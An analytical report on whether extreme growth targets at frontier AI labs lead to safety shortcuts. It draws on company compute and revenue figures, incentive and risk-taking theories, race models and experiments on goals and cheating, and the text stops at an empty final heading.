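# Extreme growth targets at AI companies and their effect on safety decisions

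## What the targets are and which safety decisions they might affect

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders set very large growth targets, which are stated goals for users, usage, revenue, computing power or the date when a model will gain some new ability. A founder often picks the target. The same leaders decide how long to test a model, which safeguards to keep, how many people and chips to give to safety work, and whether to stop a release. It is hard to tell whether the targets change these safety decisions, because the labs with the largest targets also face strong rivals, need enormous sums of money, and employ people who sincerely think that moving fast is safer.

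### Goals, forecasts, deadlines and slogans

A stretch goal is a target so high that nobody yet knows how to reach it with present methods and resources. In 2011, the management scholar Sim Sitkin and colleagues identified two defining features of such goals, extreme difficulty and extreme novelty. A sales team that must sell 10% more will find it hard but knows what to do, whereas one that must sell ten times more has to invent a new method. Its managers cannot know beforehand what that method will be or what other work the team will drop to make room for it.

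A forecast can contain the same number as a target, but it is only what someone expects, so a forecaster who misses was wrong but hasn't failed. A deadline sets a date, often for work that everyone knows how to do. A slogan has no number or date, so nobody can fall short of it.

Companies shift between these kinds of statement. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, held a livestream about the automation of AI research. Altman gave a forecast for an AI "research intern" by September 2026, saying "we think it is plausible", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He was firmer about a full automated researcher, and TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying "Our goal is by March 2028". Pachocki presented both dates as plans, The Decoder reported. By September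 2026 OpenAI was also calling the intern a goal, and said it had reached it.

The shift in wording from forecast to goal matters for safety because a manager responsible for a goal has a reason to meet it, while someone who has only made a forecast can easily lower it when problems arise.

### The main targets and where they stand

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced person a few days. The company set the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. It also reported that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the claim, since an intern works under direction, but it shows how loose the definition is. A company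 can meet a loosely worded target on time without cutting anything. OpenAI has kept its March 2028 date for a later system and says it is making "strong progress" toward it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes that system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

OpenAI's computing target has moved several times. Fortune (2025) put the company's commitments that November at roughly $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of capacity (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor), when its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year. One person in Fortune's profile said that Greg Brockman, the co-founder in charge of the build-out, took the attitude that failure was not an option. The same person said, "It's really about, how do we break the laws of physics?"

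In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. Futurism, citing CNBC, treated this as a cut to well under half of the earlier $1.4 trillion, but the cut was smaller than it looks because Altman had spread that sum over about eight years. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a new projection of $750 billion, and a company presentation from the same month gave about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which relays the Financial Times' account of that presentation, warns that the February figure covered "compute" and the July one "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the gap may be due to the different definitions. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt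 AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). By mid-November it had signed contracts worth roughly $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That figure is rough because AIStockWire is a small tracking site whose totals mix firm orders with upper limits.

xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wrote publicly in July 2025 that the company aimed to have computing power equal to 50 million of Nvidia's H100 chips within five years, or by mid-2030. xAI was then training its models on about 230,000 chips, so the goal meant growing roughly 200-fold. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

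At Google, Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to double its capacity for serving AI every six months and reach a thousandfold increase in four to five years, for about the same cost. The two targets are consistent, since ten doublings over five years make a 1,024-fold increase. The cost condition makes this a stretch goal, because with unlimited money Google could buy more machines.

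Anthropic belongs on the list with a reservation, because its revenue growth is extreme but most of the public record consists of results, not announced targets. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, gives run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Anthropic had told investors that the rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The company very likely beat that forecast, since its revenue for July to September was $16,956 million, an annual pace of about $68 billion. Rijo (2026) reports that figure from the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, along with $1,382 million for the same quarter a year earlier.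 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculates that revenue grew 47% over the quarter, down from 144% in the one before.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2026), "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center." The contrast with OpenAI has since weakened. Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure by the time its shares began trading in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

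### Where the habit comes from, and who can keep it up

Startups were setting ambitious growth targets before the AI boom. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, defined a startup in his 2012 essay *Startup = Growth* as a company designed to grow fast. He advised founders to pick a weekly growth rate and judge each week by whether they hit it. He considered 5 to 7% a good rate, and a company growing 7% a week becomes about 34 times larger in a year. Sam Altman later ran Y Combinator before moving to OpenAI full time.

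Venture capital rewards this way of thinking because a few huge winners pay for all the failures. Graham wrote in the same year that two companies, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three quarters of the value of everything Y Combinator had funded. An investor in that position gains little from a company that grows safely to a moderate size. For most startups, the worst result of overreaching is bankruptcy, which falls on people who chose the risk. Graham did not write his advice with frontier labs in mind, and a lab that overreaches may harm people who never agreed to the risk.

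Many chief executives would like to set impossible targets, but a founder needs control to keep one in place over objections. That control comes from votes, board seats and the loyalty of staff. A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who object. Even without those votes, a founder can overcome a board's opposition if staff would leave with them, as Altman did at OpenAI in November 2023.

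Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the company's seven co-founders together 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Employees get a separate class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which is based on the first version of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

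Founder control makes the choice between growth and safety depend more on what a few people want, but it does not by itself favour growth. A founder who can ignore directors can also ignore shareholders, and so can cancel a profitable release. An ordinary chief executive would have to defend that decision.

### The safety decisions at stake

Four kinds of decision could plausibly give way to a target.

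- How long to test a model before release, and whether outside testers get a turn. Testing usually comes last, so any delay earlier in the project eats into it unless someone moves the launch date.
- Which safeguards to build and keep. A filter that refuses dangerous requests also refuses some harmless ones, and a chatbot that ends a troubling conversation loses usage. This is where goals for daily users, at OpenAI and xAI, would bite.
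- How many people and how much computing power to give to safety work. Safety researchers draw on the same chips as the teams that train and sell models, and a promise of chips costs nothing until someone has to hand them over.
- Whether to train or release a model at all, or to halt once work has begun.

A company can halt work on one model and move most of the freed chips to others. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI reports that over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. The restriction changed which models researchers worked on, but the total amount of work in the training runs that OpenAI analysed stayed nearly the same. Whether a halt is evidence of restraint therefore depends partly on how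 the company reallocates the chips.

These decisions are also coming faster. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026, in a passage Rijo reproduces, that it "may imminently meet" one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, Anthropic's safety framework, ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. OpenAI has set a target date for achieving much the same capability.

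### Would a lower target have changed the decision?

Suppose a lab shortens its testing in a month when it is trying to reach a record number of users. The target may not have affected that decision. It caused the decision if the lab would have tested for longer with a lower target or none, and everything else the same. There are three other possible explanations for the shorter testing.

Competition also influences AI companies' decisions. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 model won wide praise, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo directing OpenAI to concentrate on ChatGPT and its underlying models for eight weeks. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, report that he postponed advertising and shopping features that the company was counting on to break even by 2030. The threat from a rival therefore overrode a financial target, which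 suggests that targets don't drive every decision at OpenAI. The episode also shows how hard it is to assign causes. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 during the code red, but Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the timing was not directly related to the memo, although the extra resources had helped. Anthropic also makes an argument based on competition. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

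The need for capital is harder to separate from the targets, because the targets create much of it. Stan reports that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, while its annual revenue climbs from roughly $36 billion to $350 billion. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments the company owes whether or not it uses the machines. If a lab in that position delays a model, it loses revenue but still owes the payments. In a statement that appears in *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026), OpenAI describes the arrangement as a flywheel in which more computing power makes better models, better models bring in more money, and the money buys more computing power. It seems fair to count the resulting need for cash as an effect of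 the target when leaders signed for the computing power long before they had the revenue, as OpenAI's did in 2025, but not when the company was scrambling for chips to serve customers it already had.

Another possible explanation is the belief that moving faster is safer. OpenAI writes that it pursues automated research partly because this "could help us solve alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Pachocki argued in a September 2026 essay that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, and it does sound that way, but a person can hold the view honestly. Someone who did would both set an early date for the automated researcher and accept shorter tests on the way, so the target and the decision would go together without either causing the other. Pachocki's position is mixed,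 however. In the same essay, Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and warns that no lab can responsibly go on scaling at full speed for much longer.

The explanations predict different things, so evidence may help tell them apart. If competition is the cause, shortcuts should follow rivals' launches, and labs with very different targets should take similar shortcuts. If the cause is a shortage of money, shortcuts should cluster before funding rounds and ease off afterwards. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, before the stock-market listing, so a shortage of money would not easily explain a rushed test there next spring. If a lab sincerely believes in speed, it should spend generously on safety work that doesn't slow it down, and be willing to stop when the danger becomes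 concrete. That belief gives it no reason to weaken a chatbot's safeguards to increase daily usage, since heavier use of a chatbot doesn't protect anyone.

If a growth target causes safety shortcuts, they should cluster just before the deadline or the end of the quarter, and in the teams whose success the target measures. They should also change when the target changes. OpenAI's computing target went down and then up within nine months, but the effect of those changes is hard to isolate because Google's progress, OpenAI's finances and the abilities of its models all changed in the same months. Comparisons between companies have a similar flaw, because a founder who likes risk may choose both a high target and short safety tests. Records from the time of a decision, such as a memo, a message or sworn testimony, are better evidence than either when someone with authority gives the reason for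 moving a date or dropping a safeguard. Even those records need some care, because it is easier to write that competition forced a decision than to admit wanting to hit a target.

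## Theories of how a growth target could displace safety work

A growth target can reduce safety work even at a lab where nobody wants less of it. Economists, organisation theorists and safety engineers have described several ways this can happen. Most of them were writing about teachers, shipbuilders and ferry crews, so applying their ideas to frontier labs requires some added assumptions.

### Rewarding one task among several

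Most jobs combine tasks that an employer can measure with tasks that it can't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem this creates with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. Both can be right, because a reward makes people work more and also draws their attention to whatever earns it.

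A simple example shows how. Suppose a product team divides its effort between growth work, g, and safety work, f, and that its overall gain is

b·g + s·ln(f) − (g + f)²/2

Here b is the reward for each unit of growth work, which could be money, promotion or the founder's approval. The number s measures how much the team cares about safety, and the logarithm means that the first hours of safety work matter more to the team than later ones. The last term is the strain of effort, which grows faster as the team gets tired.

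The team does best when one more unit of either kind of work brings in exactly what it costs. For growth work that means b = g + f, and for safety work it means s/f = g + f. Together these give f = s/b. The formula holds when b² is greater than s. With a smaller reward the team does no growth work at all, and its safety effort is the square root of s. When s is 4, the results are:

| Reward for growth (b) | Growth effort (g) | Safety effort (f) | Total effort |
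|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 16 | 15.75 | 0.25 | 16 |

Raising b from 4 to 8 doubles the team's total effort and halves its safety effort. The team cares about safety as much as before, since s hasn't changed, but it is busier, so each extra hour of safety work is harder to fit in. A manager would see people working twice as hard and might never notice the drop in safety effort.

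Holmstrom and Milgrom's own result is more extreme. They consider a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how careful the contractor is. If the job is worthless without care, and the contractor splits the same effort between punctuality and care, any bonus for punctuality drives care to zero. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works because they assume people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

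They find some support for this in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. They explain this by the fact that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason to look after it even with a strong reward for selling more today. A founder with a large shareholding similarly has a reason to protect the company's reputation. But nobody at the company bears the losses of strangers whom a model harms, so shareholding doesn't correct for those.

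The example depends heavily on the assumption that growth and safety work draw on the same limited effort. If the two had separate costs, g²/2 and f²/2, safety effort would stay at 2 however large the growth reward became. If growth work made safety work easier, a larger growth reward would increase safety effort. For example, subtracting g·f/2 from the sum of those costs makes safety effort rise from 4 to about 6.2 when b goes from 4 to 8. This could happen at a lab if engineers built automatic testing tools to ship products faster and the safety team also used them.

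Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer could measure the neglected task better, or forbid some of the activities that compete with it. The employer could also split the jobs, so that one person does the work that is easy to measure, with strong rewards, while another does the rest with weak ones. A separate safety team on fixed pay fits that advice. It solves the problem of divided attention, but the team still has to compete with the growth teams for chips and time before launch.

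In their model, the reward is the same for every unit of work. A growth target instead treats results that reach it very differently from results that fall short. It may not act as a reward at all if nobody's pay or standing depends on reaching it.

### Taking risks to reach the target

An aspiration level is the result that decision-makers treat as the line between success and failure. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared executives' ideas about risk with decision theory, in which a person weighs every outcome by its probability. They concluded that managers are fairly insensitive to probabilities and that critical performance targets affect their decisions particularly strongly. Managers also distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling, so someone who shortens a test to meet a launch date may sincerely consider it good judgement.

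Suppose the target is 100 and a manager cares only about reaching it. One plan will produce 90 for certain. Another has an even chance of producing 70 or 105. The risky plan is worse on average, at 87.5, but the manager prefers it because it reaches the target half the time and the safe plan never does. If the safe plan produced 101, the same manager would choose it over an even chance of 70 or 200, although that gamble averages 135. People therefore have a reason to gamble when they are behind a target and to be careful when they are ahead of it.

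If the company raises the target to 120, neither of the original plans can reach it. The manager must then find a riskier plan or stop taking the target seriously. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which also reports experiments on the question, describes how people gradually give up on a goal. They aim for a weighted average of the official goal and their recent results, and the weight on the goal is their commitment to it. If the goal is 100 and recent results are 60, people with a commitment of 0.8 aim for 92, and people with a commitment of 0.3 aim for 72. Repeated failure lowers commitment, so a plainly impossible target may do less damage than one that is slightly out of reach. A founder whose staff share the ambition can probably keep commitment high for longer.

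March and Shapira's theory has a second reference point, the survival point, which is the level of results at which the organisation fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk to close a shortfall, while those who focus on the survival point take less because they see it as a step towards bankruptcy. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, expected large firms to respond to a shortfall with more risk and small firms with less, because a large firm can survive more bad years. They studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995 and treated factory expansion as the risky decision. Among firms below their aspiration level, worse results led small firms to take less risk, while large firms took the same amount or more.

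That is a small sample from one industry. Audia and Greve found six earlier studies, of which four pointed towards more risk-taking when firms performed below their aspiration level and two pointed towards less. Ref, Hu and colleagues, in *Motivation and Ability*, still call the evidence inconclusive and say that researchers have mostly failed to separate the wish to take risks from the ability to take them. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tests the shift in attention directly.

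If the theory is right, a rich lab that has fallen behind its target is more likely to take risks than a poor one, although people usually worry more about desperate companies. However, these studies are about risk to a company's own results. A lab that fears bankruptcy might still launch on schedule because the revenue would make its finances safer, even if shorter testing increased the risk to the public.

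### Drifting towards an accident

The safety scientist Jens Rasmussen studied accidents for which no single person had chosen to take a large risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), he describes people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for efficiency, which moves everyone away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves them away from overwork. Both pressures move people towards the safety boundary.

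Hazardous industries use several layers of protection, so when one team weakens its layer, nothing visible happens, and staff don't usually see how close they are to an accident. Suppose a lab has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous fault in ten. Together they miss one in a thousand. If one team cuts its check so that it misses half of all dangerous faults, the lab misses five in a thousand, though the team may reasonably think the other two checks will cope. If a second team does the same, the lab misses 25 in a thousand. Neither change looks reckless, and nobody notices the added risk unless a dangerous fault turns up.

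Rasmussen saw this pattern in the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge. At different times, people in different departments had made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to save money or time in their own area. An ordinary variation in someone's work was then enough to cause the accident. Rasmussen argues that if an extra precaution had removed that trigger, another would very likely have caused an accident later.

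Rasmussen attributes the pressure mostly to competition and the need to cut costs, but a growth target is an effective way to pass it down through a company. Leaders set general goals, and each level below has to work out what they mean for its own work. If a founder demands that usage double by December, an engineer might be asked to finish a three-week test in two weeks, even if the founder never mentioned testing.

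This complicates the search for evidence, because shortcuts need not cluster just before a deadline. A lab might shorten a test for one launch, see nothing go wrong, and keep the shorter test as its normal practice after the deadline. There might be no memo recording the decision, because nobody thought of it as one. The theory's weakness is that almost any gradual decline in safety work would fit it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which helps check that the theory is coherent but doesn't show how often real companies behave this way.

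Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. People tend to adapt to an extra safety margin until they have used it up, and safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing. He thought it more promising to show people exactly where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. Safety frameworks are partly an attempt to do this. They set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a lab must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A threshold helps only if the lab can measure how close its model is to it.

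### Which companies set stretch goals

A company might avoid most of these problems by using stretch goals only when it could withstand the risks. *The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) argues that organisations tend to do the opposite. It analyses which organisations are in a position to benefit from such goals and which are likely to pursue them, and concludes that the goals are "most seductive for organizations that can least afford the risks".

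"The Paradox of Stretch Goals" argues that an organisation is more likely to benefit from a stretch goal if it has performed well recently and has slack, meaning spare money, people or time. Many of the new methods that staff try in pursuit of the goal will fail. An organisation with slack can absorb the failures, but one without it has to take resources from existing work. Safety work is easy to cut when its benefits are hard to see. Yet a successful organisation has little reason to attempt the seemingly impossible, while one in trouble may feel that nothing smaller will save it.

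*The Stretch Goal Paradox* (Sitkin, 2017) gives the example of Yahoo, whose chief executive fell far short of all her stretch goals over five years. The case illustrates the argument but does little to prove it. Gary and colleagues criticize advocates of stretch goals for picking companies that turned out to be successes, and a critic who picks a failure makes the same mistake. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the shipbuilding study, in which weak firms became more cautious. One possible explanation is that announcing a goal costs much less than building a factory, so a struggling company may set a bold target and then lack the means to pursue it.

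Unlike Yahoo, the leading labs may be among the few organisations that could benefit from stretch goals on Sitkin's criteria, given their revenue growth and fundraising. But slack includes computing capacity as well as cash, and a lab that has already promised all its chips to customers and training runs has none to spare for an unexpected safety problem. The theory is also about whether stretch goals help the organisation that sets them. A lab could do very well from reaching an extreme target and still have become less safe.

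### A race with no targets

Competition can reduce caution without any of these mechanisms. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution, p, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus caution wins, and its AI works safely with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster.

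A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 it thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that reduces its caution by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth p·e more to it than seeing a rival win, so its expected gain is ε·p·e/μ. Against this, it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

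p = μ/(e·n)

or full caution if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a caution of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster goes from 50% to 80% simply because there are more competitors. No team in the model has a growth target, a deadline or investors to please. A lab that cuts its safety tests may therefore be doing what it would have done with no target at all.

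A target could still make the race worse. A founder who has promised to be first, and would regard second place as failure, behaves like a team with high enmity (e). With two teams and μ at 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 cuts caution from 1 to 0.5. This extends the model, since Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed and equal across teams, but it shows why competition and targets are hard to separate, as they may act through the same motive.

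*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) adapts the idea to two states and examines their relative knowledge, their enmity and how much performance they give up for safety. For companies, the practical advice is to reduce enmity or the number of competitors. For example, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of American competition law may discourage labs from cooperating even on safety.

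The race model also gives a careful lab some reason to be ambitious, because a longer lead leads to more caution. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the leader's caution from 0.2 to 0.8. But in the model a lead is a matter of luck. If several labs set extreme targets to get ahead, their efforts may cancel out and leave them hurrying without a lead that would allow more caution.

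### The case for high targets

A company can set a stretch goal for safety itself. See, Miller and Sitkin (2023), in *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?*, surveyed American workplaces and found that healthcare organisations used stretch goals to reduce errors and waiting times, as well as to increase workloads. An AI lab could set one for reducing the number of dangerous requests that get past its filters. In the product-team example, doubling the reward for safety along with the reward for growth keeps safety effort at 1. So an ambitious growth target need not displace safety work if the safety target is equally ambitious and carries as much weight in people's careers. However, the safety target would cover only what the lab can measure, so a team that worked hard to pass a list of known tests might still neglect a danger that no test covered.

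High targets may also suit a fast-changing industry. Earlier research suggested that the best aspiration level is lower when conditions are turbulent. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (2025) shows that it can instead be higher when a company judges itself by its rank among competitors, as labs often do. This finding concerns the company's long-run performance and leaves open the effect on safety.

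The argument that growth pays for safety is stronger. Safety researchers need salaries, chips and access to advanced models, and a lab with little revenue can provide few of these. If a lab's budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while the share spent on safety falls from 10% to 3%, its safety spending still triples. Growth also brings influence, because governments are more likely to consult a leading lab when they write rules, and rivals are more likely to copy its safeguards. If a careful lab decides to stay small, its customers may go to a less careful one. Felstead also points out that labs may have some profit motive for safety if customers demand it or costly regulation is a threat.

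To include this effect in the product-team example, suppose that growth work pays for staff and computing power, so that useful safety output is f multiplied by g, and that the team divides its effort as before. When b is 4, output is 1 × 3 = 3. When b is 8, it is 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75. Safety output rises even though safety effort halves, so counting only hours would miss the increase. But at b = 16 output is only about 3.94, and it can never exceed 4, while growth effort keeps rising. If the danger grows in proportion to the company, safety output falls further behind as the company grows. Whether growth pays for enough safety therefore depends on how fast the danger grows and whether the company spends the money on safety.

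Another argument is that releasing models early reveals their faults while the models are weaker and the stakes are lower. Testers can't think of everything the public will try. This is a good reason to release early, but a weaker reason to grow quickly. Suppose a fault causes harm once in every 100,000 conversations. A trial of a million conversations should produce about ten cases, enough to notice. A billion conversations would produce about 10,000, and most of those would harm someone without teaching the lab anything new. The argument for wide release is stronger for a fault that appears once in 100 million conversations, because a small trial would probably miss it. In both cases the lab has to be willing to pause and fix what it finds, which is hardest when it is behind on a target for user numbers.

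## Experiments on difficult goals, cheating and risk-taking

Experimenters can assign targets at random to separate a target's effect from the competition, money worries and beliefs that usually come with it. On average, people given a hard target are otherwise similar to people without one, so a clear difference in their behaviour is probably due to the target. The drawback is that the tasks are small and artificial, and participants cannot harm the public.

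### Claiming success after a near miss

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters, and repeated this for seven rounds with different letters. One group was told only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round but wasn't paid for reaching it. The rest had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it. The goal was set at a level that only the top tenth of students had reached in a pilot test.

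The students then marked their own work, with dictionaries and at least 25 minutes to do it. For each round, they ticked a box on a separate answer sheet to report whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, nobody wrote their name on anything, and workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes. Students in the paid group started with $14 in an envelope and returned whatever they had not earned. The students did not know that an extra final round had given each of them a unique set of letters, which appeared on both the workbook and the answer sheet. The researchers could therefore match the two and check each claim against the actual words without learning who had made it.

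| | Do your best | Goal, no pay | Goal with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Rounds with nine or more valid words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 14.8% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

The unpaid goal hardly changed how often students made nine words, but it increased how often they claimed to. False claims were most common when students fell just short of the goal. Students with a goal who overstated their results in some rounds and reported accurately in others averaged 7.46 valid words in the overstated rounds and 5.00 in the accurate ones. The goals seem to have increased the number of students who cheated more than the number of times each of them cheated.

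Most students in every group were honest. Only one person in the paid group kept money for a round he or she admitted failing, and the amount was one dollar. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to justify taking the money after making a false claim.

The evidence is stronger for the paid goal than for the unpaid one. For the unpaid goal, the comparison is between 10 of the 44 students given that goal and 6 of the 57 doing their best. The 2004 article gives a probability of 0.048 that chance alone would produce so large a difference, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but it uses a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2002), an earlier version of the article, reported 0.096 for the same comparison and described it as marginally significant. The difference between the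 paid group and the students doing their best is significant on either a one-sided or a two-sided test.

Some of the false claims may have been honest mistakes. The researchers reasoned that careless students would undercount as well as overcount, and students with goals almost never undercounted. But this check misses students who wrote nine words without noticing that one broke the rules, and so overcounted with exactly eight valid words. Such mistakes may explain many of the false claims in the group with no goal. They don't easily explain why the rate more than doubled among students with a goal, unless those students were quicker to accept a doubtful ninth word. Giving oneself the benefit of the doubt in this way is less serious than lying and probably more common at work.

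Whether people lie more after a near miss may also depend on how quickly they had been progressing. Nishioka (2018), in *Goal-setting and unethical behavior*, predicted that people whose progress had been steady or speeding up would lie more if they narrowly missed a goal than if they missed it by a lot, but that the size of the miss would matter little for people who had been slowing down. Two experiments gave this prediction some support.

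### Repeated goals and attempts to replicate the effect

A company that reaches one target usually sets another. In a 2014 experiment described in Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez tested the effects of setting a series of goals. They paid 159 undergraduates to do several tasks. Some students had high goals throughout, some had low goals throughout, and some had goals that rose or fell. Others were told only to do their best. More students cheated when their goals were high. Welsh and Ordóñez attributed this to depletion, the idea that self-control is limited and that people who have used it up on hard work are less able to resist temptation.

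The depletion explanation is doubtful. The experimenters varied people's goals, not their self-control, so frustration or a growing sense that nobody was checking could have produced the same pattern. *What Causes Unethical Behavior?* (Belle and Cantarelli, 2017) combined 137 experiments from 73 articles and found mixed results on whether depletion makes people behave worse. If depletion is the cause, a company could reduce cheating by giving staff a rest between launches, but rest won't help someone who cannot reach the goal honestly.

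It is also uncertain whether difficult goals increase unethical behaviour. In *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment whose design closely resembles the one by Welsh and Ordóñez. The 101 participants worked on a search task for five rounds, with goals that stayed high, rose or only asked them to do their best. Keith did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour, but the experiment was small, with about 34 people for each kind of goal if Keith divided them evenly. If 10% of people cheat without a goal and 30% cheat with one, roughly as in the word-puzzle experiment, comparing two groups of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Keith's result therefore weakens the case for an effect but does not refute it.

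Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020) proposed a different mechanism in *Motivated to disengage* and developed it over three studies in the laboratory and the field. They argue that a high goal leads to moral disengagement, a change in people's moral reasoning that makes a questionable act seem acceptable. The theory treats commitment to the goal as an important condition for the effect. Schweitzer and colleagues had also measured commitment, and found no significant difference between the students who overstated their results and those who didn't. If moral disengagement is the right explanation, it applies more readily to safety decisions than depletion does, because someone deciding whether a test has run long enough can usually find a respectable reason to stop.

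Belle and Cantarelli combined the results of multiple experiments and found that challenging goals and time pressure increased unethical behaviour, that monitoring reduced it, and that moral reminders reduced cheating. These combined results are better evidence than any single experiment, but they still depend on the quality of the original experiments. A year later, several research teams repeated a much-cited experiment on moral reminders, following a plan they had published in advance, and found that the reminder had no observable effect on cheating (Medical Xpress, 2018). The finding about goals could also fail to hold up if the original experiments were weak.

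Research on students provides only indirect evidence. *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty* (2023) covers 33 studies with 19,787 participants, and the results are mixed on whether students who want to show their ability cheat more. These goals were mostly the students' own motives rather than assigned by experimenters, and many of the studies relied on self-reported cheating.

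### Running an airline with an extreme profit target

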